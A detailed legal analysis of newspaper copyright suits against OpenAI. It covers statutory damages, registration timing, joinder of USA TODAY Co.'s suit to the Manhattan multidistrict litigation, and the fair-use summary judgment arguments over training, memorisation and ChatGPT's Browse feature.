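To get more than $30,000 for a work, the publishers would have to prove that OpenAI acted wilfully. The Seattle Times and Newsday argue that the news lawsuits filed since December 2023 put OpenAI on notice. USA TODAY Co. could make the same argument about GPT-5.6, but not about WebText, which OpenAI assembled years before those suits. OpenAI could answer that it honestly believed its training was fair use.

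### Why the date of registration matters

An owner that registers its copyright late can still sue for infringement, but usually cannot get statutory damages or recover lawyers' fees. For those remedies, section 412 (*Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement*, U.S. Code, 2021) generally requires the owner to have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication.

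Suppose a fictional newspaper, the *Port Ashby Courier*, published its gas-main investigation on 1 March and a chatbot developer copied it on 10 March. If the *Courier* registered the article in May, it could claim statutory damages. If it waited until July, it would have to prove its losses or the developer's profits.

Late registration may not help with later copying either. New York's federal courts treat a continuing series of infringements as starting with the first one. If OpenAI copied an unregistered article for GPT-2 and used it again for later models, it could argue that the whole series began in 2019. The publishers could reply that it is a new infringement when GPT-5.6 fetches the article from their website to answer a question.

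In a Texas case, Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, sued a defendant named Harris over 6,186 articles. Harris objected that the copyright registrations attached to the complaint covered only some of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. OpenAI could raise the same objection against USA TODAY Co., and neither Editor and Publisher nor PayAuthors reports how many articles the company registered in time.

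Section 412 does not restrict damages for CMI violations. Richner Communications and the 29 co-plaintiffs that brought only CMI claims can therefore seek statutory damages without having registered any copyrights.

### Whether an issue or an article is one work

Copyright law does not define a "work" for counting awards, as the Harvard Law Review's *Second Circuit Holds That an Album of Music Is a Compilation* (2011) points out. But section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. A newspaper issue is a collective work, which is a type of compilation, so OpenAI can argue that an issue containing 80 articles entitles the publisher to one award instead of 80.

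OpenAI's best authority is *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), in which the Second Circuit allowed only one award per music album because the copyright owners had chosen to issue their songs as albums. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court rejected a test used by other appeals courts, based on whether each part has economic value of its own. Dow Jones relied on that more generous test in Texas, but USA TODAY Co. sued in Manhattan, where *Bryant* is binding.

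The publishers still have good arguments for counting each article. The Second Circuit has held that a defendant cannot reduce the number of works by combining them itself. In that case, the defendants had put separately copyrighted songs on the same CDs. By the same reasoning, OpenAI did not turn hundreds of thousands of articles into one work by putting them in one dataset.

Newspapers also publish articles individually online. In 2011 a Manhattan judge allowed the record companies suing the file-sharing service LimeWire to seek an award for each song they had also released individually. An article with its own web page is more like those songs than like a track sold only on an album.

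How a publisher registers its work could complicate this argument. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Newspaper Issues*, each issue is a separate collective work, although the registration may also cover articles the publisher fully owns. In its guidance on *Collective Works*, the Office warns that registering articles this way "may have important consequences" because a collective work counts as one work for statutory damages.

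The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) proposed letting publishers register a month of updates to a news website as one collective work, and it adopted the option in July 2024. The law firm Wiley concluded in *Copyright Office Proposes Streamlined Registration Option for News Websites* that a publisher would be limited to $150,000 in damages per infringer for each month of infringement. The Copyright Alliance (2024), which represents copyright owners, argued that publishers should also receive damages for individual articles they own that have independent economic value.

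The difference is large enough to determine whether the publishers can reach $250 million. If all 19 newspapers printed an issue every day, they would have published about 20,800 issues in the three years before the suit, and the demand would average about $12,000 per issue, well within the ordinary range. If each website's monthly output counted as one work, there would be only 684 works in the same period, and the publishers could recover at most $102.6 million for them, even if OpenAI had infringed wilfully. They would have to make up the rest with older articles, CMI violations or proof of actual losses and profits.

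### What the other publishers want

| Suit | Filed | Damages sought | Average per title |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | December 2023 | "Billions of dollars" | Not meaningful without a total |
| The Intercept; Raw Story and AlterNet | February 2024 | At least $2,500 per violation | No total stated |
| Nine MediaNews Group newspapers | November 2025 | More than $10 billion | About $1.1 billion |
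| Richner group | June 2026 | No sum stated | None |
| The Seattle Times and Newsday | September 2026 | No sum stated | None |
| USA TODAY Co. | October 2026 | More than $250 million | About $13 million |

MLex's summary of the amended complaint that the eight Alden papers filed in August 2026 gives no sum either. The totals sought by the Center for Investigative Reporting, Ziff Davis and U.S. News are unclear.

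The New York Times says in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that the defendants owe it billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages. If it qualified for a separate award for each of its more than three million registered works, even the minimum of $750 per work would total more than $2.25 billion.

A suit that names no total may still involve more money than USA TODAY Co.'s. The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet sought at least $2,500 for each time ChatGPT used one of their stories, according to Fortune (2024). At that rate, one violation for each of Raw Story and AlterNet's 400,000 or more articles would come to at least $1 billion. If the two sites could prove violations only for their 56,781 web addresses in WebText, the minimum would be about $142 million.

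The nine MediaNews papers "seek damages in excess of $10 billion", according to their complaint as quoted by Infrastructure Brief. The Decoder reported that they cited the maximum amounts of $150,000 per work and $25,000 for removing copyright information. To reach $10 billion at $150,000 per work, they would need to prove wilful infringement of about 66,700 works.

The nine papers' demand per title is more than 80 times as large as USA TODAY Co.'s. This ratio is a poor measure of the strength of either case or the value of the journalism, because the law awards damages per work and per CMI violation, not per newspaper. A paper with a long registered archive could therefore justify a much larger claim than one with few registrations. The ratio also gives USA TODAY, a national daily, the same weight as a small local paper.

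The plaintiffs may also have calculated damages differently. The nine papers emphasised the statutory maximums, while USA TODAY Co. may have assumed a lower award per work or fewer eligible works. Both demands are for "more than" the stated figure, which leaves room for a larger award. Microsoft's presence as a defendant in the MediaNews suit doesn't automatically double the damages, because defendants who are jointly liable for infringing a work owe one award between them.

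Rothwell Figg represents both groups of newspapers, so different law firms' habits alone cannot explain the gap. The firm may have given its clients different estimates, or the clients may have wanted different things from their suits.

### What AI companies have agreed to pay

Licences give a rough idea of what companies pay publishers voluntarily. The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that three of OpenAI's news licences are together worth more than $300 million. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's licence with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. USA TODAY Co.'s demand is similar in size to what OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay that one large publisher. But the News Corp agreement covers future access and the display of articles in answers, while the lawsuit seeks compensation for past copying.

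The largest lawsuit payout for comparison is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors and publishers, announced in September 2025. It covered about 500,000 works, or about $3,000 each. At that rate, USA TODAY Co. would receive $600 million for 200,000 articles, more than twice the $250 million figure in its demand.

The settlement concerned books that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic therefore still faced a trial over its pirated library. Statutory damages for 500,000 works could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion, which gave the company a strong reason to settle.

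The registration requirement greatly reduced the number of books in the settlement. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many were duplicates or fell outside the class. The class included only books with a copyright registration that met deadlines similar to those in section 412. The number of newspaper articles, put at "hundreds of thousands", could fall in the same way.

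Some copyright owners thought they could do better by suing on their own. The publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books opted out and sued Anthropic, OpenAI and several other AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). Its suit also relies on the allegation that the companies trained their models on pirated books.

USA TODAY Co.'s reported claims concern articles that crawlers collected from the web, so the $3,000 rate does not directly apply. If a court followed Alsup's approach, OpenAI would argue that it had lawfully accessed pages the newspapers had put online. The publishers would have a stronger reply for paywalled articles, if they could show how OpenAI got them. Because the range of statutory damages is the same for news articles and books, they would also have to persuade a jury that an article deserves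 as much as a book.

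## Whether the suit was joined to the earlier cases

As of 5 December 2026, published accounts do not show whether the court has joined USA TODAY Co.'s suit (*USA Today Co., Inc. v. OpenAI Foundation*, No. 1:26-cv-08892) to the earlier cases. On 17 October, PayAuthors said only that the publishers had filed it in the district that hosts the multidistrict litigation (MDL). Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI* also places it in New York federal court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows the MDL closely, covered the complaint and was still reporting on the litigation in November. It named no judge for the new suit and mentioned no request to treat it as related to the others, no entry in the MDL and no stay.

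This lack of coverage is weak evidence either way, because reporters rarely cover the assignment of a judge. The court's case number would settle that point, since filings in Manhattan carry the judge's initials after assignment. The suit by nine MediaNews Group papers, for example, became 1:25-cv-09904-SHS, for Sidney H. Stein. PayAuthors gives the USA TODAY Co. number without initials, but new complaints often lack them, as the Richner group's did.

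### Two routes into the MDL

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Rules of Procedure* (2026) use "tag-along" only for suits filed outside the district that hosts the MDL, though lawyers often use the term for any later suit on the same facts. A suit filed in the host district is a "direct-filed" action, and the Panel does not need to act on it. USA TODAY Co. sued in Manhattan, so its suit is not a tag-along case under the rules, and the absence of a transfer order from the Panel does not show whether the suit was joined to the earlier cases.

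A true tag-along case enters an MDL in these steps:

1. A party or lawyer already in the MDL tells the Panel's clerk about the new suit. The rules require this of anyone who is also involved in that suit.
2. The clerk may issue a conditional transfer order, relying on the reasons the Panel gave when it created the MDL. If the clerk decides that the suit does not belong there, a party can still ask the Panel to transfer it.
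3. The clerk holds the order for seven days. Any party can object in that time, and the Panel treats silence as consent.
4. If a party objects, it has 14 days from the clerk's notice of the objection to file a motion explaining why the suit should stay where it is. The Panel considers the motion at its next suitable session, usually without hearing the lawyers in person.
5. The transfer takes effect when the host court's clerk files the order. Until then the original court keeps control of the case, and its deadlines continue to run.

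Rule 13 of the Southern District of New York's *Rules for the Division of Business Among District Judges* (2026) sets out how a suit filed in Manhattan can go to the judge who has an earlier related case. A plaintiff that considers its suit related to an older one says so on the cover sheet and files a short statement of its reasons. The court then sends the new suit to the judge who has the related case with the lowest docket number. That judge accepts or rejects it, although a committee of judges can overrule the decision. Without such a request, the court assigns the suit at random, as usual.

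OpenAI could also start the process by writing to whichever judge received the suit and asking for a transfer. If that judge agreed that the cases were related, the judge with the lowest-numbered case would decide on the transfer. The Times's suit dates from 2023 and is before Stein, so a request based on it would probably reach him.

Under Rule 13, the court considers whether the suits concern similar parties or events, whether their facts overlap substantially, whether separate judges might issue conflicting orders, and whether separate handling would waste effort. A shared defendant or legal question is not enough by itself. USA TODAY Co.'s suit is a strong candidate under these criteria because it concerns the same developer, the same WebText and Common Crawl collections and many of the same witnesses. The main difference is the alleged answers from GPT-5.6. The court adopted these rules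 to manage its own workload, however, and they give neither side a right to a particular judge.

Each side would have reasons to want Stein to hear the case. OpenAI originally asked for a single judge. The publishers' lawyers know Stein's rulings well, and many of those rulings favoured their other clients. *List of OpenAI's losses in discovery grows long* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 4 December 2025) judged that OpenAI had lost nearly every major dispute in the MDL and that its request for one court had backfired. Stein later ruled against publishers too, dismissing Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim 11 days after that post and refusing to let the newspapers expand their case against Microsoft eight months after it.

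### What happened to other late cases

The table gives the last reported position of each suit.

| Suit | Where and when filed | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Nine MediaNews Group newspapers | Manhattan, 26 November 2025 | Before Stein, who asked on 11 December 2025 why the suit should not wait; outcome not reported |
| U.S. News & World Report | Manhattan, 26 November 2025 | Not reported |
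| Gracenote | Manhattan, 10 March 2026 | Before Stein; stayed by agreement on 21 April 2026 |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | Filing details not reported | Before Stein; stayed by agreement on 21 April 2026 |
| John Carreyrou and others | Began as part of a suit against eight AI companies | Joined the MDL in May 2026 |
| Richner group | Manhattan, 24 June 2026 | Not reported |
| The Seattle Times and Newsday | Manhattan, 4 September 2026 | Not reported |
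| Emmerich Newspapers and others | Mississippi, 2 October 2026 | Conditionally transferred to the MDL by November 2026 |
| Boone Newsmedia | Mississippi, date not reported | Still in Mississippi in November 2026 |
| USA TODAY Co. | Manhattan, 8 October 2026 | Not reported |

Like USA TODAY Co., Gracenote began by suing in Manhattan. Gracenote supplies data about television programmes and films, and alleges that OpenAI used that data for training. Law360's *Gracenote Media Services, LLC v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) lists Stein as the judge. Six weeks after the suit began, Stein approved an agreement between the two sides to pause it.

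Stein approved a similar agreement in Encyclopaedia Britannica's case on the same day. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay* reproduces its terms. The agreement pauses every deadline until Stein has ruled on summary judgment in the MDL's active cases. Within 30 days of those rulings, Britannica and OpenAI must file a joint report proposing next steps. Either side can ask Stein to end the pause sooner for a good reason.

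The blog attributed the stays to timing, since both plaintiffs sued when the other parties had almost finished exchanging evidence. That reasoning applies even more strongly to USA TODAY Co., which sued more than a month after the summary judgment motions began, so a stay is plausible if the suit is before Stein, but no published account reports one.

Stein can also order a stay without both sides' agreement, and considered doing so with the nine MediaNews papers in December 2025. The one-page *Order* (2025) gave the papers until 22 December to argue against waiting for four older cases, those of the Times, the Daily News papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. OpenAI and Microsoft had until 2 January 2026 to respond. The order did not itself impose a stay. It carries the MDL's title and number as well as those of the newspapers' own suit, so Stein was already handling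 that suit as part of the MDL.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September in support of its summary judgment motion, lists five news cases on its cover: the same four and Ziff Davis. It does not list the cases brought by the nine papers, U.S. News or the Richner group. Their absence could mean that those cases were stayed, or that they were on a slower schedule and the parties were still gathering evidence. The Seattle Times and Newsday filed their complaint on the same day as OpenAI's motion, so they could not have taken part in that round.

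Carreyrou, the investigative journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, also sued OpenAI, and those claims joined the MDL before Stein by agreement. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *John Carreyrou's copyright suit v. OpenAI now officially joined with MDL cases*, the parties agreed to separate them from the claims against seven other AI companies and move them to Manhattan. The original judge approved the arrangement before withdrawing from the case. The claims against OpenAI now have their own docket number, 1:26-cv-03625. USA TODAY Co. would not need such an agreement because it sued only OpenAI and was already in the right court.

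Emmerich Newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft six days before USA TODAY Co. sued OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Newspaper Chain Emmerich* (2026) describes a group of small publishers: Emmerich, whose titles include the Greenwood Commonwealth and the Yazoo Herald; the owner of the Ojai Valley News in California; and four Coopwood companies that publish regional titles such as the Mississippi Business Journal. They allege that OpenAI and Microsoft copied tens of thousands of their articles. They rely on tests by The New York Times, Ziff Davis and other publishers already in the MDL to show that ChatGPT can repeat news stories.

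That reliance makes it harder to argue that the Mississippi suit should proceed separately. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the Panel's clerk had issued a conditional transfer order, but did not say whether anyone had objected or whether the transfer had taken effect. Boone Newsmedia's suit was still in the same Mississippi court at the time. The two suits may differ only in timing, since the clerk acts on a suit after learning of it.

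### What joining would change

Joining the multidistrict litigation would most clearly help USA TODAY Co. with evidence. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, citing the parties, noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had already handed over petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of training data by April 2025. USA TODAY Co. could ask to use that material and the testimony of witnesses whom other publishers had already questioned. It would still need to find its own articles in the data, and it would probably need new evidence about GPT-5.6.

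The publishers would also have the same two judges as everyone else in the MDL. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and Stein hears appeals from Wang's orders and decides motions that could end a claim. Without that arrangement, judges in the same building can disagree, as Rakoff and McMahon did over copyright management information. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* quotes an observer who thought technology companies would want McMahon's view to prevail, and that giving the cases to Stein made this harder. But with one judge, a mistaken ruling would affect every publisher in the MDL until an appeals court corrected it.

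If USA TODAY Co. joined the MDL, it would keep its own claims and demand for damages, and would still have to prove both. Joining would not commit it to a shared trial, and any trial would take place in Manhattan.

A suit transferred from Mississippi should return there for trial, but few transferred suits do. Burg Simpson (2022), a law firm, cites a Congressional Research Service finding that more than 97% of transferred cases end in the court that receives them, through dismissal, summary judgment or settlement. That figure covers all MDLs, including large groups of injury claims that companies often settle together, so it is only a rough guide to a copyright dispute. Under its rules, the Panel is also reluctant to send a case back unless the MDL judge suggests it.

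### What another publisher's victory would mean

If the Times won, USA TODAY Co. would not receive a judgment or any of the damages, but it might be able to use the result. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a new plaintiff to hold a defendant to a finding already made against it in someone else's case. The issue must be the same in both cases, and the earlier court must have actually decided it.

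Fair use would only partly meet that test. How OpenAI trained GPT-3 is the same question for every publisher, but the harm to the Times's subscriptions differs from the harm to the Detroit Free Press. The Court also advised judges to refuse this shortcut to plaintiffs who could easily have joined the first case but chose to wait. OpenAI could raise that objection against USA TODAY Co., which sued almost three years after the Times.

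The rule works in only one direction. If OpenAI defeated the Times, USA TODAY Co. could still argue the point, because it had no chance to present its own case. In practice, Stein would probably apply the same reasoning to similar facts, and a Second Circuit decision on a question of law would bind every judge in Manhattan. All of this holds whether or not USA TODAY Co. is in the MDL.

### Sharing a law firm

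Rothwell Figg represents USA TODAY Co., the Times, U.S. News and both groups of Alden papers. Sharing a firm may explain why their complaints are similar, but it does not connect the cases in court. When the first eight Alden papers sued, they already had the same firm and court as the Times, as Axios reported, but the Panel did not create the MDL until a year later.

A law firm that represents more than one publisher can reuse legal arguments and its knowledge of how OpenAI builds its models. It usually cannot use confidential documents from one client's case in another's without permission, because courts commonly restrict them to the case they came from. An order from Stein could give access to those documents to both USA TODAY Co. and publishers with different lawyers, such as the Richner group.

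## The fair-use motions in the earlier cases, September to December 2026

On 4 September 2026, about five weeks before USA TODAY Co. sued, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers in five earlier cases each asked Judge Stein for summary judgment. The publishers, known in the litigation as the News plaintiffs, are The New York Times, the eight Daily News papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. As of 5 December, no published account reports a ruling.

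### What each side asked for

OpenAI wants Stein to rule that training on the publishers' articles was fair use. It makes the same argument about Browse, its name for the ChatGPT feature that fetches web pages to answer a question. OpenAI also argues that even if Browse isn't fair use, the publishers gave implied permission by not blocking its crawler. It also wants judgment on the claims that it removed copyright management information (CMI).

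Microsoft asked for judgment on every claim the Times and the Daily News papers still had against it, according to PPC Land. The publishers asked Stein to reject the fair-use defence and find the companies liable for copying at five stages: collection, training, grounding, output and one that is blacked out in the public version. At first they pressed the grounding and output claims only against Microsoft, because they were waiting for a decision on their request to penalise OpenAI over its chat records.

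The publishers also want Stein to rule that statutory damages are due for each article, not each newspaper issue. Such a ruling would help USA TODAY Co. too.

### The 10.8 million works

The publishers have listed more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 from the Times published between 1928 and 2024. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts say the company used only 6.3 million of these in training. OpenAI argues there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million or so.

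The publishers seek judgment only for close matches and would leave weaker ones to a jury. The Times and the Daily News papers first remove quotations, digits and punctuation. An article then qualifies if at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the companies' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. USA TODAY Co. could use a similar test to match its WebText entries to articles it owns.

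Another source was a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. OpenAI obtained it from the Linguistic Data Consortium, whose licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development. OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the collection, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), but this does not rule out other uses.

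OpenAI also says it filtered out the publishers' websites with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. But paywalled text could have reached OpenAI through Common Crawl, whose crawler saves pages without running the code that checks for a subscription, as PPC Land notes.

### The *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings

OpenAI relies on two June 2025 rulings by federal trial judges in San Francisco. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and fair use. The authors challenged only the copying that went into the model, not the chatbot's answers. Alsup noted that the training had not given the public copies or close imitations of their books. Anthropic later settled the claims over its library of pirated copies.

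Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on a record he described as thin. He suggested that other copyright owners could win with a theory called market dilution, which the plaintiffs had barely raised. Under this theory, a model trained on books can produce so many competing books that demand for the originals falls, even if none of the new books copies an old one. The publishers now quote his remark that news may be more vulnerable to such competition than other kinds of writing.

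Neither ruling settles the claims about news in chatbot answers. The authors who sued had not shown that the models' output competed with their books, whereas the Times says that ChatGPT and Copilot compete with its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. Neither case involved a chatbot fetching the day's news, and the rulings don't bind judges in New York. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) still cited both as trial-court decisions in late October, with no appeal ruling in either.

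On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, decided another AI training case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, had used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool, and a trial judge had rejected its fair-use defence in 2025. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind Stein. OpenAI has told him that its own case is different, which suggests that the ruling did not favour Ross.

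The Times wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, but their precedents do not necessarily favour publishers. OpenAI's main authority is the Second Circuit's decision in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). The court held that it was fair use for Google to scan millions of books without permission and build a search tool that showed users short extracts.

### The purpose of the copying

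On the first fair-use factor, OpenAI argues that publishers write articles for people to read, while it used the articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world.

The publishers reply that they and the companies have the same purpose, delivering news to readers. They cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a copier who shares the original's purpose needs a particular justification. The publishers say the companies have none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news to develop general abilities (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). If true, the admission weakens the case for copying news. It could also hurt the publishers, because articles that added little to the models would be worth less as training data.

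OpenAI says the publishers are confusing training with Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current events. The criticism is fair when applied to an argument about training alone, but it makes Browse harder to defend, because a user who asks for today's news wants the same information as a newspaper reader.

OpenAI also points out that the publishers use its models. The Times, for example, has a tool called ChatExplorer that runs on them. In November 2024, however, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the Times hand over more evidence about its use of AI. According to the SDNY Blog, Wang held that the companies had not shown the evidence was relevant, since fair use depends on what the defendant did with the works.

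### The kind of work and the amount copied

On the second factor, OpenAI stresses that news is factual. Its examples include sports results from 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. Copyright claims in works like these are unusually weak, and the argument has less force for a long investigation written in a reporter's own style.

On the third factor, the publishers emphasise that the companies copied whole articles. OpenAI replies that courts should look at how much text reaches the public, as the Second Circuit did in the Google case. The third factor therefore depends largely on how often ChatGPT repeats articles.

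### How often ChatGPT repeats articles

OpenAI's best-known figure comes from its expert, who searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or about one in 830,000 conversations.

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, about 0.5% of its logs, and the publishers accepted, according to the National Law Review. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed handing over only the conversations that a keyword search linked to the publishers' works. Wang refused, partly because conversations without copied articles also help show how people use ChatGPT, which bears on fair use. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

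In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argued that the sample was no longer representative. OpenAI had replaced almost a tenth of the selected conversations, more than a million because it had kept deleting chats and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. They also say OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations after the Times sued.

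OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions. Wang said these made it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The publishers later learned about another 78 million conversations. OpenAI told the court that these came from the same body of data as the sample and contained nothing new.

The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to find that the full logs would show "substantial and systematic" copying. No published account reports a decision. Outsiders can check little of this dispute because the public documents conceal most of the key witness's testimony, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

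The publishers' experts also searched ChatGPT logs and, according to OpenAI, found similarly low rates. Both sides ran further tests:

| Who ran the test | Method | Result reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 word-for-word matches |
| Publishers' experts | Searched ChatGPT conversations | Matches in 0.000002% to 0.00011% of conversations, depending on the publisher |
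| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 randomly chosen works and collected more than 68,000 answers | No word-for-word matches |
| OpenAI's expert | Used more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 works, one from each outlet | 2.3% of the text, on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Used more than 250 million prompts, including on non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of the text of each, on average |

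The conversation logs are good evidence that ordinary users rarely received word-for-word copies, unless the missing conversations were very different. But few people ask ChatGPT to recite an old article, so the logs are a poor test of what the models memorised. The 250 million prompts are a better test. OpenAI emphasises the low percentages, but if the 2.6% rate applied to the Times's six million works, the models could reproduce parts of about 157,000 articles.

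In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations that predated its filter for blocking copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Added to the 20 million, they make 108 million, the number OpenAI says the experts examined. In their opening reports, the experts identified 68 alleged cases of copying in that larger set.

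### The effect on the market for news

OpenAI's main evidence on the fourth factor is a study by the economist Avi Goldfarb. Goldfarb examined whether individual people visited the publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT, and found no effect. There was too little data to do this for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so Goldfarb looked at their overall traffic. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised this work without producing a study of their own.

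OpenAI also notes that the Times has more subscribers than ever and that Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5% in 2025. This growth does not rule out losses, because both companies might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Ziff Davis's position has since worsened. In August 2026 it wrote $54.8 million off the value of its health business as advertising revenue fell.

The publishers argue that the companies must prove a lack of harm because fair use is their defence. They cite Microsoft's internal records showing that people clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing searches. The public version conceals the size of the difference. The publishers also quote Microsoft's lead lawyer, who said that chatbots are "designed to answer your question" and not just to provide links (MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright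 case* (2026)).

The publishers also cite the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who said that in June 2025 Google was collecting 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, and OpenAI was collecting 1,500. These figures show that OpenAI sends websites few readers relative to the pages it collects, but not how many of its users would otherwise have visited those sites. The click-through figures are more direct evidence of replacement, although they concern Microsoft's product.

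OpenAI says that even a proven loss would not count as market harm if readers stayed away because ChatGPT had told them the facts. The Second Circuit reasoned in the Google case that copyright does not protect an author from losing sales in that way. This is probably OpenAI's strongest argument on this issue, because it does not depend on how many readers the publishers lost.

The publishers rely on market dilution to get around that argument. They calculate that someone could use OpenAI's models to generate a million 500-word news articles for about $6,800. They cite Prism News as an example of such competition, saying it runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. But on 6 October, Stein struck out a study of dilution that plaintiffs in the MDL had submitted. OpenAI had complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers failed to disclose that they had paid for the study, and the plaintiffs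 did not oppose its removal.

The publishers also argue that unlicensed copying costs them fees that other AI developers already pay. Sag, a law professor who supports neither side, argues that existing deals do not prove harm, because some of the payments are for access to material or for avoiding a lawsuit. Sag also argues that copyright owners cannot claim a market for transformative uses and that nobody could license text on the scale of the internet.

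### Browse and implied permission

OpenAI says that when ChatGPT uses Browse, it turns a question into a search query and sends it to Bing, which returns links and short extracts. ChatGPT then chooses which pages to open, selects relevant passages and writes an answer with links. By OpenAI's count, more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were only Bing extracts. OpenAI may have retrieved the page itself for the remaining copies, less than 4%, and those copies are probably closer to the GPT-5.6 answers in USA TODAY Co.'s complaint.

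OpenAI's argument that it had implied permission depends on robots.txt files. The company announced its browsing crawler in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the crawler. OpenAI says it could reasonably take that delay as consent.

The publishers answer that copyright owners do not have to opt out. They also say that they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing. They can cite *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), in which a Manhattan judge rejected a similar defence from a news-monitoring service. OpenAI says the judge in that case had no expert evidence about robots.txt.

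The argument is in some tension with OpenAI's success against Ziff Davis, when Stein treated a robots.txt file as a mere request. If ignoring that request broke no rule, it would be odd for a publisher's failure to make one to count as permission. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only copies OpenAI made before a publisher blocked its crawler, so it may not help OpenAI defend recent answers from GPT-5.6.

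### The missing bylines

OpenAI argues that the copyright management information (CMI) claims fail if training was fair use, an argument Judge Chhabria accepted in a second *Kadrey* ruling. It also says that its programs were designed to extract readable text and that losing a byline was a side effect. The publishers say the programs were designed to remove CMI.

Finally, OpenAI denies that the missing bylines concealed anything. Its expert judged that users would usually have known the source of the copied text in 63 of the 68 cases the parties found, often because they had put part of the article in the prompt.

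The Second Circuit's 2026 decision in *McGucken v. Shutterstock* supports OpenAI on intent. The photographer lost a copyright management information (CMI) claim because Shutterstock had removed data from every image mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information.

### The US government and the outside briefs

The Trump administration supported OpenAI in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this appears to be the first time the federal government has taken a position in one of these AI training cases. The statement is advisory, so Stein does not have to follow it.

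The department argues that courts must judge each use separately, and that training reveals nothing to the public. It rejects market dilution because copyright protects an author's expression and not a whole genre. It notes that the writer Joan Didion learned by typing out Ernest Hemingway's stories, and says that by Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed him damages for every later piece. The publishers could reply that Didion, unlike an AI model, could not produce a million articles for $6,800.

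The Department of Justice also warns that licence fees could mean only the largest technology companies can afford to train models. It says publishers could still sell access to live or paywalled material, as USA TODAY Co. already does. Its support is limited to training, and it accepts that answers reproducing an article raise separate questions, so the statement gives OpenAI little help with the GPT-5.6 examples.

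ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the publishers asked Stein to give the statement "little weight". They can point out that the government has been inconsistent, since the U.S. Copyright Office appeared to support the dilution theory in its May 2025 report, which the department urges Stein not to follow.

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and organisations outside the litigation. Hendrix lists the News/Media Alliance, the Authors Guild's allies in publishing and entertainment, and the filmmaker Ken Burns among those supporting the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and several technology trade groups supported the companies.

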